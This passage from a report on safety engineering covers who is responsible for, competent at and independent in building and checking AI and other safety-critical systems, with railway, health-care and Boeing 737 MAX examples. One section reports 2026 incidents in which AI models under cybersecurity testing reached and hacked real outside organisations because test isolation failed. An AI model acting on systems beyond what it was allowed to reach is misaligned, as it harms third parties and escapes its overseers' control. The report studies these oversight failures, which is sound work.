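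6. Follow each failure along the arrows and change the kind of responsibility where necessary. A person who had a duty may become morally answerable or legally liable. An AI system can become only a cause. An actor who did the task properly keeps the original label, even if the outcome was bad.

The first four steps produce the plan, and the last two produce one or more analysed versions of it. Engineers can include both in the safety case as evidence that they looked for weaknesses in the division of duties as well as in the design.

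### The diabetes program from start to finish

In the plan for the diabetes program, clinic staff maintain the patient database. They are labelled "1..N" because many people at many clinics have added to it over the years. The developer uses the database to train and test the program. A health regulator assesses the program as a medical device, and the body that writes national clinical guidelines supplies the thresholds for high and low risk. The doctor uses the program's prediction, along with the patient's records and answers, to decide on treatment.

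The engineer then asks how the database could fail. Among records that included the patient's background, Ryan and colleagues found about 20 from less deprived patients for every one from a more deprived patient. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived group, against about 5% for the others. A checker who looked only at the whole database could miss this difference, because the overall share of missing data is about 5.5%. The program was trained on few records from more deprived patients, and those records are less complete, so it is more likely to be wrong about these patients.

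The causes of the gaps in the data are unclear. Some clinics may test and report differently because of funding, and patients in deprived areas may find it harder to get appointments. One missed blood test makes almost no difference to the database, so it would be absurd to trace a wrong prediction to one nurse. Nobody has the job of collecting data to train the program, either. The staff did their own jobs, and the developer used the results for training.

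Ryan and colleagues therefore add a task to the plan, "compensation for bias", and assign it to the developer, who has the skills to estimate missing values and create additional training data. They then repeat the analysis, assuming that the developer manages only part of the task.

| Actor | Task or output | Possible failure | Responsibility if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic staff (1..N) | Maintain the patient database | Done only in part, so the training data is biased | A tiny causal share each |
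| Developer | Compensate for bias, then train and test the program | Bias only partly removed, so training is insufficient | Moral: must justify what it did |
| Diabetes program | Prediction* | Opposite of the true risk | Causal only |
| Doctor | Decide on treatment | Incorrect | Moral, and possibly civil liability |

The developer can defend itself if it reduced the bias as far as possible and was open about what remained. The doctor is still at the end of the chain and may become a liability sink. Ryan and colleagues argue that she is better off than before, because she now knows to question predictions for deprived patients and can justify overruling them. That is true when she overrules a prediction, but if she accepts one that proves wrong, the warning could make her legal position worse because she knew about the weakness.

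The developer is the right choice for the new task, but it can only estimate a missing blood test result, not get the patient tested. Its estimates also have to come from a database with few deprived patients. Someone in the health service would have to take responsibility for improving record-keeping at the clinics with the most gaps, a task that the example only touches on. The developer could also measure the program's accuracy separately for deprived patients, so that the doctor gets a figure along with the warning.

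The method is largely untested. Ryan and colleagues report encouraging comments from experts, but no formal study with safety engineers in industry and no trial on a real safety case. They had the accident report when they drew the Tempe diagram, which made it much easier to know which boxes to include. They also accept that nobody can document every decision in an AI supply chain. Whoever draws the diagram has to choose what goes in, and the guidewords cannot prompt questions about a task or resource left out. The diabetes example shows the method finding something that a matrix could easily have hidden, though its authors already knew about the gaps in the data.

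### Written roles in railway law and English health care

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/762* (2018) sets the requirements for train operators' safety management systems in the EU. An operator must define and document the responsibilities, accountabilities and authorities of everyone whose role affects safety, from management downwards, and tell them what these are. Top management keeps overall accountability.

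A manager who delegates a safety task must do so in writing, and the person receiving it must understand and accept it. That person must also have the authority, competence and resources to do the work without interference from other parts of the business. ATG's arrangement, in which the head of operations was also the safety manager, would have been hard to reconcile with this rule. Requiring acceptance is also an easy way to find gaps, because a person asked to accept a task has a reason to point out if it is impossible or belongs to someone else.

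The operator must also identify and control the risks of work it contracts out, write each contractor's responsibilities and required competence into the contract, arrange to exchange safety information with the contractor, and monitor the contractor's performance. If the freight train's operator had bought its obstacle detector as a service, it would still have had some responsibility for comparing the training images with winter conditions. However, the regulation cannot guarantee that anyone will think to make this comparison.

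In England, health IT standards require both the supplier and the user of a system to appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that put the systems into use. The officer must be an experienced, registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, and makes sure that the organisation follows its plan for managing clinical risk. The work centres on the hazard log, a running record of known hazards and their controls, and on the safety case built from it.

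For the diabetes program, the developer's officer would naturally record the limited data on deprived patients as a hazard. The hospital's officer would then judge whether its doctors could manage the remaining risk. Two named people would have considered the problem before a doctor faced it during a consultation. But both work for organisations that may be keen to use the program, and neither can assess a hazard that the other has not disclosed.

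### Who had to keep the tests off the internet

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models being tested had reached the systems of outside organisations. The developers had all used the same contractor, Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks. The tests used simulated computer networks, but some of the machines were connected to the internet when they should not have been.

Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it says its instructions told the models they had no internet access. It blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular for the difference between the instructions and the set-up, and says neither company knew of it until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Either company could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the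 transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It first counted three incidents. By September, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations with the problem, all built by the same partner.

Meta attributed the incident to its contractor, Irregular. According to a paraphrase of Meta's 5 August statement in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Google confirmed three cases of its own on 18 September. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, also attributed the changes to the contractor when she said that Google had worked with its partner on "the changes they've now made to their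 testing processes" (quoted in Eastern Eye, *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional. The company also admits that its engineers gave a fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. It explains that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, that set-ups vary, and that a round of testing usually takes only 48 to 72 hours. So two companies can easily have different beliefs about whether a given test has internet access. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions and agreeing them with the customer.

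In their accounts, neither Anthropic nor Irregular states which company had agreed to ensure the tests were isolated. There is a good case for holding the contractor responsible, since it built the environment, chose the names and sold its expertise in this kind of work. But the developers supplied the models, and Anthropic ran its models without the monitoring and misuse filters that protect its public products. Isolation was therefore the main protection for outsiders, and Anthropic had strong reason to confirm that it was in place.

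The railway rules do not apply here, but they suggest a sensible division of responsibility. The contractor would configure and test the isolation under a contract that set out this duty. The developer would still have to control the risk of the contracted work, so it would check the evidence before allowing a test to start. In a responsibility matrix, the contractor would be responsible (R) and the developer accountable (A). Meta and Google may be right about who made the mistake, but that does not settle whether they should have caught it. Anthropic's promise to check its suppliers more rigorously is closer to what a train operator would have to do.

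Legal responsibility remains unresolved. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* found no public statement from Irregular or its customers on whether they had told regulators or whether the outside organisations were considering legal action. Corrective measures may not be carried out if nobody is responsible for them, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained to the same publication that Irregular had given no dates for its measures and had not named anyone responsible for them.

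Telling all the customers about a fault they shared was a further task, and no single developer could do it. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it informed the relevant developers late that month (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). In early August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), and Google's cases did not become public until six weeks later.

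On 16 October 2026, three US government agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these organisations should assess the risks before an evaluation and start only when their leadership is satisfied. The practices cover both a developer and its testing contractor, so the two would still need to agree in writing whose leadership gives the final approval.

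## Competence: who is able to build, check and accept AI

A written division of duties only works if the people who accept the duties can carry them out. Competence is this ability, and it is specific to a task. An engineer may be competent to analyse the hazards of a braking system but unable to judge whether a camera system's training images cover winter conditions.

*Recommendation for Use Nr 03*, which the EU's railway agency (ERA) wrote for the bodies that assess railway safety, defines competence as the combination of knowledge, skills and practical experience that a person, team or organisation needs "to be able to do a particular task properly". A job title is no evidence of competence. Uber's safety manager, for example, had no experience in safety management. Long experience is weak evidence if it comes from a different kind of system, and a certificate shows only that its holder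 once passed a test.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, divides a safety engineer's competence into five parts:

- domain knowledge, meaning how the system works and how failures spread through it;
- standards expertise, meaning what the safety standards and approval procedures require;
- operational experience, which comes from repairing systems and investigating incidents;
- contextual understanding, meaning how the same fault can matter more in one place than another;
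- judgement about how likely and how severe a harm is, which improves when engineers see how their earlier predictions turned out.

A compliance specialist may know ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, by heart but not understand a car's control system well enough to spot a new way it could fail. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm is a minor fault in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia, who may not react to a warning. Few engineers are strong in all five parts, so organisations usually have to combine the competence of several people.

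### How an organisation shows its competence

Under EU Regulation 402/2013, an assessment body judges whether a company that wants to change part of the railway has managed the risks properly. The body must meet ISO/IEC 17020, the general standard for inspection bodies. It must document the education, training, technical knowledge, skills and experience that its inspection staff need, and how it chooses people for each job. It must also employ or contract enough competent people.

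A national accreditation body then checks the assessors. ERA expects it to examine the evidence of staff competence, interview a sample of the staff, and review or observe a sample of their work. The interviews and work samples test whether people can do what their records suggest.

The assessment body must be competent as a whole, but no single member of staff has to meet every requirement. ERA considers it more important for one team member to understand the whole system and its connections with the rest of the railway than for the team to include the best expert in a single field. The team can call in specialists when needed. This is sensible, but it relies on the team to recognise which specialists a project needs, and a team that knows nothing about machine learning may not know what to ask.

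The formal requirements might not expose that weakness. ERA's areas of competence follow the structure of the railway: infrastructure, energy, signalling, rolling stock, operations, maintenance and data services. Machine learning is not a separate area. Assessors must also know the railway safety standards EN 50126-1 and EN 50126-2, or equivalents, and have experience of using them. ERA accepts this as evidence that they are also competent in systems engineering and functional safety. A team could probably meet these requirements with experience of conventional systems alone.

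### Why machine learning splits the work

*Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note by France's rail safety authority, EPSF, gives an example that shows why data scientists and safety engineers need each other. A camera system on a driverless train classifies what is ahead as no obstacle, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, animal, tree or rock. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a train stopped next to it.

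A data scientist testing a system that identifies objects ahead of a train needs an analysis of the train's hazards to know which mistakes to count. Mistaking a rock for a tree does no harm, since the train brakes for both, but mistaking a person for smoke makes the train accelerate towards them. Accuracy, which a data scientist would naturally measure first, does not distinguish between these mistakes, so a system with 99% accuracy could be making either one in the remaining 1% of cases.

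The safety engineer who identifies the dangerous mistake must then judge whether the developers have made it rare enough. EPSF describes three sources of error. The chosen type of model may be unable to separate the categories accurately, the training images may leave out situations the train will meet, or the training may not find the best available settings. Engineers who study hazard analysis do not normally learn to tell these apart. The assessor needs to know enough about both hazard analysis and machine learning to follow the safety argument from the train's reactions back to the training images.

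### What official bodies have said about the gap

EPSF, the French authority, says in the foreword to its 2023 note that it "has no expertise in the field of machine learning." It published the note to encourage discussion between machine learning experts and railway safety experts. It expected this lack of expertise to matter after an accident, when investigators at the train operator, EPSF and the accident investigation bureau would have to explain why a model gave a particular answer. They might need special knowledge and tools to do so.

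EPSF staff returned to the problem in a later conference paper, *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues distinguish investigators, who have time to bring in outside specialists, from operators, who must decide quickly with the skills and tools they already have. Both groups need to be able to question the model's output, but the paper does not specify what training they should have.

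EPSF has since trained staff in AI. *Contrat d’objectifs et de performance 2026-2030* (2026), its agreement with the French state, also commits it to trying one use of AI a year. The first two are analysing safety studies of level crossings and answering legal questions. EPSF must also update its "doctrines", which include *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), the French original of the note. This is only modest progress on the gap that EPSF described, because using a language model for office work is a different task from judging a trained obstacle detector.

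In September 2018, an employee of the EU's rail agency, ERA, wrote that the legal requirements for assessors' competence were "too broad" for national accreditation bodies to check uniformly. For rolling stock, for example, it was unclear whether assessors had to show competence in brakes, wheelsets and aerodynamics separately. This was ERA's reason for writing more detailed guidance. It was not an audit finding, and it does not show how many assessors lacked the necessary skills.

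The guidance supplied much of the missing detail, but the wider problem of uneven practice remains. In December 2025, ERA was still working to make the use of Regulation 402/2013 more uniform, and it presented that work at a meeting in France. According to EPSF's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), people in the industry still disagree about how to apply the regulation more than ten years after it came into force. They disagree about the regulation as a whole, which covers more than assessor competence.

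The safety consultancy Adelard lists the competences that operators of AI systems will need in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). They are digital skills, basic computing, an understanding of AI and data, awareness of ambiguity in language, ethics, and knowledge of the nuclear task itself. The last is the most demanding, because Adelard thinks operators should in a sense be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. An operator who cannot do this will have difficulty recognising a wrong answer.

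Adelard reviewed the effects of machine learning on nuclear regulation for ONR in 2020, and ONR helped fund a trial of AI regulation in 2023. By March 2026 a list of relevant skills existed, but Adelard still treated defining the competences operators need as a subject for future research.

### How an AI draft could make an expert worse

Companies short of safety engineers may hope that AI can do some of the work. Large language models can draft a hazard analysis in minutes. Siddique, an independent researcher, reports that some vendors and consultants claim to cut certification effort by 60% to 80%. Usually the AI writes a first draft and an engineer reviews it.

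Siddique theorises that an AI's draft narrows what the engineer reviewing it considers. If an AI's analysis of a care robot concentrates on collisions and mechanical faults, the engineer may check those carefully and never consider how a confused resident might behave. Siddique calls this the "competence shadow" and attributes it to four mechanisms. The right-hand column gives the share of the engineer's normal ability that Siddique assumes would remain after each one.

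| Mechanism | Effect on the reviewer | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Thinks mainly within the draft's categories | 0.8 |
| Attention | Spends most of the time checking what is in the draft | 0.3 |
| Confidence | Drops some hazards because the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Gets 24 hours instead of 40, because the draft was quick | 0.6 |

The losses multiply, so the first three leave 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 of the reviewer's usual ability to find hazards that the draft has missed. Time pressure reduces this to about 0.101, or a tenth.

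Let h be the share of all hazards that the engineer would find alone, a the share that the AI finds, and s the share of the engineer's ability that survives the four mechanisms. In simplified notation, the share that they find together is

Q = a + (1 − a) × s × h

In Siddique's worked case, the engineer alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI 65%. The result is

Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.101 × 0.85 = 0.68

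The engineer finds 85% of the hazards alone but only 68% with the AI's help. If the AI's draft had no effect on the engineer's thinking or time, the two together would find 95%.

Siddique states that the draft stops doing harm once the AI finds 74% of the hazards, but this does not follow from the paper's own formula. Setting Q equal to h and solving for a gives

a = h(1 − s) / (1 − sh)

which is about 0.84 here. An AI that found 74% would bring the total to only 76%. It would have to be almost as good as the engineer before the engineer could safely start from its draft.

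### What supports the numbers

Siddique derived these results but did not test them by experiment. Siddique describes the four values as illustrative and acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. However, the argument also holds for smaller losses. If each mechanism reduced the reviewer's ability by only a tenth, the pair would find 84.5% of the hazards, slightly fewer than the engineer alone.

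Some of the assumptions are probably too pessimistic. In the formula, an engineer who spends 30% of the time looking for missing hazards finds 30% as many, but people often find the obvious ones early. Other assumptions are too optimistic, namely that the reviewer keeps every correct hazard in the draft and that wrong entries do no harm.

Siddique recommends choosing how to work with AI separately for each task. In one alternative, the engineer writes the first analysis and then asks the AI to find gaps, for which the paper calculates a result of 0.90. That calculation leaves out time pressure, even though Siddique's definition of the arrangement includes it. The table below compares the arrangements with and without the same 40% cut in time. The 0.68 and 0.90 are Siddique's results, and the other results for working with AI apply the paper's formulas and assumptions.

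| Arrangement | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Engineer drafts, AI looks for gaps | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The order of work therefore matters a great deal if the engineer keeps the full time, but hardly at all if managers cut that time by 40%. Siddique also gives 88% for people and AI working separately, but this assumes three engineers instead of one. Three engineers reviewing an AI draft would reach 73% on the same assumptions.

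The closest experimental evidence comes from outside safety engineering. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, cited by Siddique, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. This supports the idea that AI help can make skilled people perform worse, but it does not show how large the effect would be on a hazard analysis.

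The studies of AI-generated hazard analysis that Siddique cites mostly judge how useful or correct the output was, whereas the formula requires the share of all hazards that the AI found. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of the responses they examined. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Newer models may do better.

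That share is hard to measure because nobody can be sure they have listed every hazard before a system enters service. An experiment could partly avoid this problem by using an old design whose hazards were discovered later. Some engineers would analyse it alone, some would start from an AI draft, and others would do their own analysis first and then consult the AI. Siddique calls for controlled comparisons of this general kind.

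### Replacing experts or hiding that they are missing

Suppose a company has only a junior engineer, who would find 40% of the hazards alone. If the engineer instead reviews the AI draft from the worked case, the share of hazards found rises to 66% under the formula. This is a large improvement, and a company that cannot find an experienced engineer has a good reason to want it.

An experienced engineer reviewing the same draft would reach 68%. The two analyses would be almost equally good, so managers might see little reason to pay for the experienced engineer, who would have found 85% without the draft. In Siddique's model, AI therefore partly makes up for missing expertise but also hides that it is missing. The draft helps a company with no expert, but a company that has one would waste most of that person's ability by making them start from it.

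The junior engineer's 66% is also optimistic, because it assumes that a beginner can recognise which of the AI's suggestions are correct. A trial by the French authority, EPSF, gives some reason to doubt this. It tested generative AI on the European technical rules for train control and signalling. The relevance of the answers improved by 11% when staff added explanations of the tables and diagrams to the source text, and by 9% when they rewrote the instructions. But the answers were still incomplete and sounded certain about matters that were often less clear-cut. EPSF concluded that only experts in the subject could use the system in its current state, which would exclude the beginners who most need the help. This was one trial on one set of rules, and answers about regulations are easier to check than suggestions about unknown hazards.

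AI can also support an expert without replacing the expert's own analysis. Adelard suggests that an AI system could alert operators when its output differs from their decision, leaving the final decision to them. This might catch mistakes in complex or monotonous work, but Adelard warns that operators could come to rely on the alerts and lose their skills. EPSF is also concerned about excessive dependence on algorithms, and fears that if safety management documents become easier to produce, train operators could understand their contents less well.

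For now, AI looks more useful as a second check on a competent engineer than as a substitute for one, and companies should not count the time it saves until they have measured what the engineer misses. Assessors will also have to change how they judge competence, because a polished hazard analysis is weaker evidence of an engineer's ability if AI may have written most of it. Siddique suggests asking whether the engineer or the AI worked first, whether the AI was good enough for the task, and who or what identified each hazard. Nobody can yet reliably determine whether the AI was good enough. An accreditation body could learn more by asking the engineer during the interview to identify the hazards in a small, unfamiliar system without AI.

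## Independence between the people who build and the people who check

A competent engineer can still overlook a fault in their own design, or find one and keep quiet because their manager wants to ship. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, separates builders from checkers for both reasons. Different people are less likely to share a misconception, and someone who judges safety should be free from pressure from colleagues, supervisors or commercial interests. LDRA's *RAMS (EN 50126, EN 50716, EN 50129)* lists the mention of commercial pressure as a change from the previous standard. Separation reduces these risks, but people with similar training can still miss the same fault.

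### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) defines the same three.

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. It frees them from the builders' way of seeing the system. If a second simulator would cost too much, the two teams can share one, but the checkers should test it separately in case it hides errors.

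Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation from the developers. They decide what to examine, how and in what order, and which problems to raise, so a manager with a deadline cannot steer them towards the easy parts. The National Research Council wants them to report to the developers and the system's managers at the same time. In an example from IEEE (2004), the customer's managers receive the reports and decide what goes to the developer. IEEE accepts other arrangements if the project records who is responsible and who reports to whom.

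Financial independence means that an outside organisation controls the budget for checking, so the project cannot divert the money before the checkers have finished.

An organisation can have one kind without another. In the early 1990s, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director instead of the Space Shuttle programme, which gave it managerial independence. But some of the money for its checks came from the Shuttle programme. The National Research Council describes four common arrangements:

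| Arrangement | Who checks | Independence from the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside team reporting to a part of the customer's organisation that is not involved in development | Technical, managerial and financial |
| Modified | A separate company, directed and paid by the same organisation as the developers | Some technical and managerial |
| Internal | A team in the developer's company, under different managers | Some technical and managerial |
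| Embedded | A team working beside the developers, under the same managers | Only the checkers' own integrity |

The US Navy used the classical arrangement for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. The Shuttle programme combined a modified arrangement with internal teams at its contractors.

NASA later made one facility responsible for independent checks and funded it separately from the projects. However, according to NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a project that qualifies for checks the facility cannot afford must pay for them itself or obtain a waiver. The checks can therefore lose their financial independence when the facility is short of money.

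### How far apart the standards put them

In the general safety standard IEC 61508, the required distance between builder and assessor grows with the SIL. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the rule:

| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor | Preferable in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | – |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
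| 4 | Independent organisation | – |

The standard favours a more independent assessor when a company has little experience with similar designs, the system is complex, or the technology is new. A machine-learning component at SIL 2 or 3 should therefore normally have the more independent assessor.

According to the guidance in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a group within the same company may qualify as an "independent organisation" if it has separate management and resources and the necessary skills. A small company may have to look outside the company even for an independent person.

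Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes a process-industry assessment in which one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site interviewing staff and spot-checking the main documents. An assessment is compulsory before start-up and at intervals afterwards, perhaps every five years. With so little time, even independent assessors depend heavily on what the builders show them.

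EN 50716 describes individual jobs in more detail. Designers turn requirements into a design, and implementers turn the design into software. Testers run the software and compare its behaviour with the specification. Verifier, validator and assessor are separate roles, and the validator must agree or disagree with the software's release.

The table shows which of these roles one person may combine under the standard's rules on organisation. Basic Integrity is the grade below SIL 1.

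| Roles held by one person | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer and implementer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designer or implementer, and tester of the same component | Yes | No | No |
| Designer or implementer, and verifier or validator | No | No | No |
| Tester and verifier | Yes | If another verifier or a validator reviews the testing | If another verifier or a validator reviews the testing |
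| Tester and validator | Yes | If another validator reviews the testing | If another validator reviews the testing |
| Verifier and validator | Yes | Yes | If another validator reviews the verification |
| Assessor and any project role | No assessor required | No | No |

Designers may test components built by someone else. They may also write and run tests on their own components under certain conditions, but they cannot act as the official tester of those components.

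No designer or implementer may manage a validator or report to one. The validator may report to the project manager at SIL 1 and 2, but not at SIL 3 and 4. At the two lower levels, the manager who wants the release may therefore supervise the person who has to agree to it. Either the supplier or the customer may appoint the assessor, who may work for either of them or for a third party.

EU law also requires the bodies that assess significant changes to the railway to be independent. Jovicic explains in *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013* that the company proposing the change can usually choose the body and may use its own staff. These staff must not have helped design, build, operate or maintain the system, and they must be accredited or officially recognised. They must not suggest solutions to the problems they find, because they could end up judging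 their own advice.

This system has a gap because the company decides whether its own change is significant, and the assessment body does not review that decision. The company must document its reasons, which the national safety authority can inspect later. The freight train's operator could decide that retraining the obstacle detector's network was not a significant change and never call in the assessment body.

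The car industry's ISO 26262 handles a similar problem better. It grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and requires "confirmation reviews" of the main safety documents. For the safety case, the reviewer must be someone other than the author at ASIL A and B. At ASIL C, the reviewer must also have a different direct superior. At ASIL D, the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The hazard analysis needs the strictest review whatever the grade. That makes sense because the analysis sets the grade, so an engineer who rated a hazard too low would also weaken the later reviews.

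DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lists objectives and marks some of them "with independence". At Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 30 of 71 objectives require independence. The figure falls to 18 of 69 at Level B, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D. For verification, independence means only that someone other than the author does the check, or that a tool does an equivalent one. The checker can have the same boss as the author. Quality assurance staff also need the authority to make sure developers correct problems.

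### Dividing up a machine-learning component

None of the nine roles in EN 50716 has a title that mentions data. Neither the current edition of ISO 26262 (2018) nor DO-178C (2011) has rules on who may select training images. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI at all. But ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sets out some ways of using AI in safety functions, and standards bodies are developing it into a formal standard.

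For now, an organisation has to fit the new tasks into the old roles. The following division of tasks applies the railway rules by analogy to the freight train's neural network, assuming it had to meet SIL 3.

| Task | Who should do it | Closest rule in EN 50716 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and label the training data | Designer and implementer | Builders may not verify or validate |
| Collect and hold the test data | Tester | Builders may not be the tester of their own component |
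| Set the pass mark | Requirements manager, using the hazard analysis, with the validator's agreement | None that keeps this person apart from the designer |
| Agree to the release | Validator | The validator may not report to the project manager |
| Judge whether the system is safe enough | Assessor | The assessor may hold no project role |

Choosing the training data counts as design because the data largely determine what the network does. A safety engineer can insist that the data include images of snow, but someone who selects the images should not later certify that the selection was good enough.

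The test images need stronger protection than an ordinary test does. Suppose a network passes if it misses no more than 10 obstacles in 1,000 images, or 1%. A network with a true miss rate of 1.5% has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If developers retrain it ten times without improving it, and test every version, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 70%. That figure is too high because it assumes the ten results are independent, when every version is tested on the same images. But developers who can see the images can also tune the network to them, which raises the chance of passing.

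The tester should therefore keep the test images from the developers and limit how many times they can attempt the test. The developers still need to see some failures to correct them, so the tester can release those images and replace them with new ones. Replacing images costs money, and a project manager who controls the test budget can easily refuse to pay.

The railway rules allow one person to write the requirements, design the software and implement it, even at SIL 4. This is a weakness when the software is a neural network. A verifier can compare conventional code with its requirement, but much of the safety argument for a neural network may rest on a single pass mark, and a developer who already knows the network's score should not choose that mark. The requirements manager should set it before training starts, and the validator should have to approve any later change.

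### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an outside regulator, approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which used conventional software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) records that the FAA approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017 as the 12th derivative of the 737. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), 737 MAX crashes killed 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

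US law allows the FAA to delegate approval work to a manufacturer's employees. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays and manages them. At Boeing, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of them. Delegation gave the FAA access to expertise it could not easily hire. Boeing's representatives could be technically independent if they had not worked on the design they were checking, but they had little managerial or financial independence.

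The crashes involved MCAS, a function that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The main steps below come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) and from 2019 reviews by the NTSB and an international panel of regulators.

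| Stage | What MCAS could do | How Boeing and the FAA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | Move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed manoeuvres, if both the nose angle and the g-force were high | Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and assumed that pilots would react within four seconds |
| 2012 | No change | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic |
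| 2013 | No change | Boeing staff chose to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, partly to avoid extra certification and training work; an employee representing the FAA agreed |
| March 2016 | Move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, also at low speed, without the g-force condition and using one nose-angle sensor | Boeing kept the "major" rating; FAA staff agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing about the expansion |

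In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that Boeing had assessed each change as acceptable.

More independent software testing would probably not have helped, because the developers had built what the specification described. The critical judgement was the hazard rating. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor, because US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. A reviewer who knew about the 2012 test and did not answer to Boeing's managers would have had good reason to question the four-second assumption.

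The FAA had the legal independence for such a review but lacked the information. The international panel found that separate groups of FAA staff had received details of MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see the whole function. Barkett and colleagues also report the congressional finding that FAA managers overruled their own engineers on certification. A regulator can have the same conflict between engineers and managers as the company it oversees.

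Delegation does not deserve all the blame, since the FAA had relied on it for decades while US airlines built up a very good safety record. Barkett and colleagues accept that their case studies show how organisations fail but do not measure how often. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House committee's final report, although the international panel made similar criticisms of the certification of MCAS.

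Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once for each high-angle event and never overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the Act, the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the FAA's behalf, and supervisors may not interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the approval.

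In February 2024, an expert panel created under that law found that Boeing had reorganised how these employees were managed and reduced the opportunities for interference. But the company could still retaliate through their pay and layoff rankings, so the reform had improved their managerial independence more than their financial independence.

Barkett and colleagues see the same conflict at developers of frontier AI models, which define, carry out and enforce their own safety evaluations. They recommend that safety staff have the authority to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. The comparison with Boeing is fair as far as self-checking goes, but it may understate the problem at AI developers, because Boeing's representatives at least had a legal duty to an outside regulator.

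### What distance costs

Independent checkers can be slow. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the further checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. An outside team also has to learn a system that an internal team already knows. During these delays, the developers may build more software on top of a fault they don't yet know about.

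Much of this delay is avoidable if the checkers start early. According to NASA's guidance, independent checks are more valuable the earlier they begin, and Jovicic wants railway assessors to start before the first risk results are available. Even in the classical arrangement, the two teams usually work closely together while reporting to different managers. However, the National Research Council warns that checkers embedded in a group may unconsciously approve its bad decisions.

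The objection that outsiders may not know enough is harder to answer. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn how to evaluate frontier AI systems by building them, so the expertise accumulates inside the companies that outsiders are supposed to check. An assessor who needs the developer to explain every result has little technical independence. Jovicic accepts that a railway company may prefer a competent internal assessor to a fully independent one where outside experts are scarce, provided the internal assessor is separate from the project.

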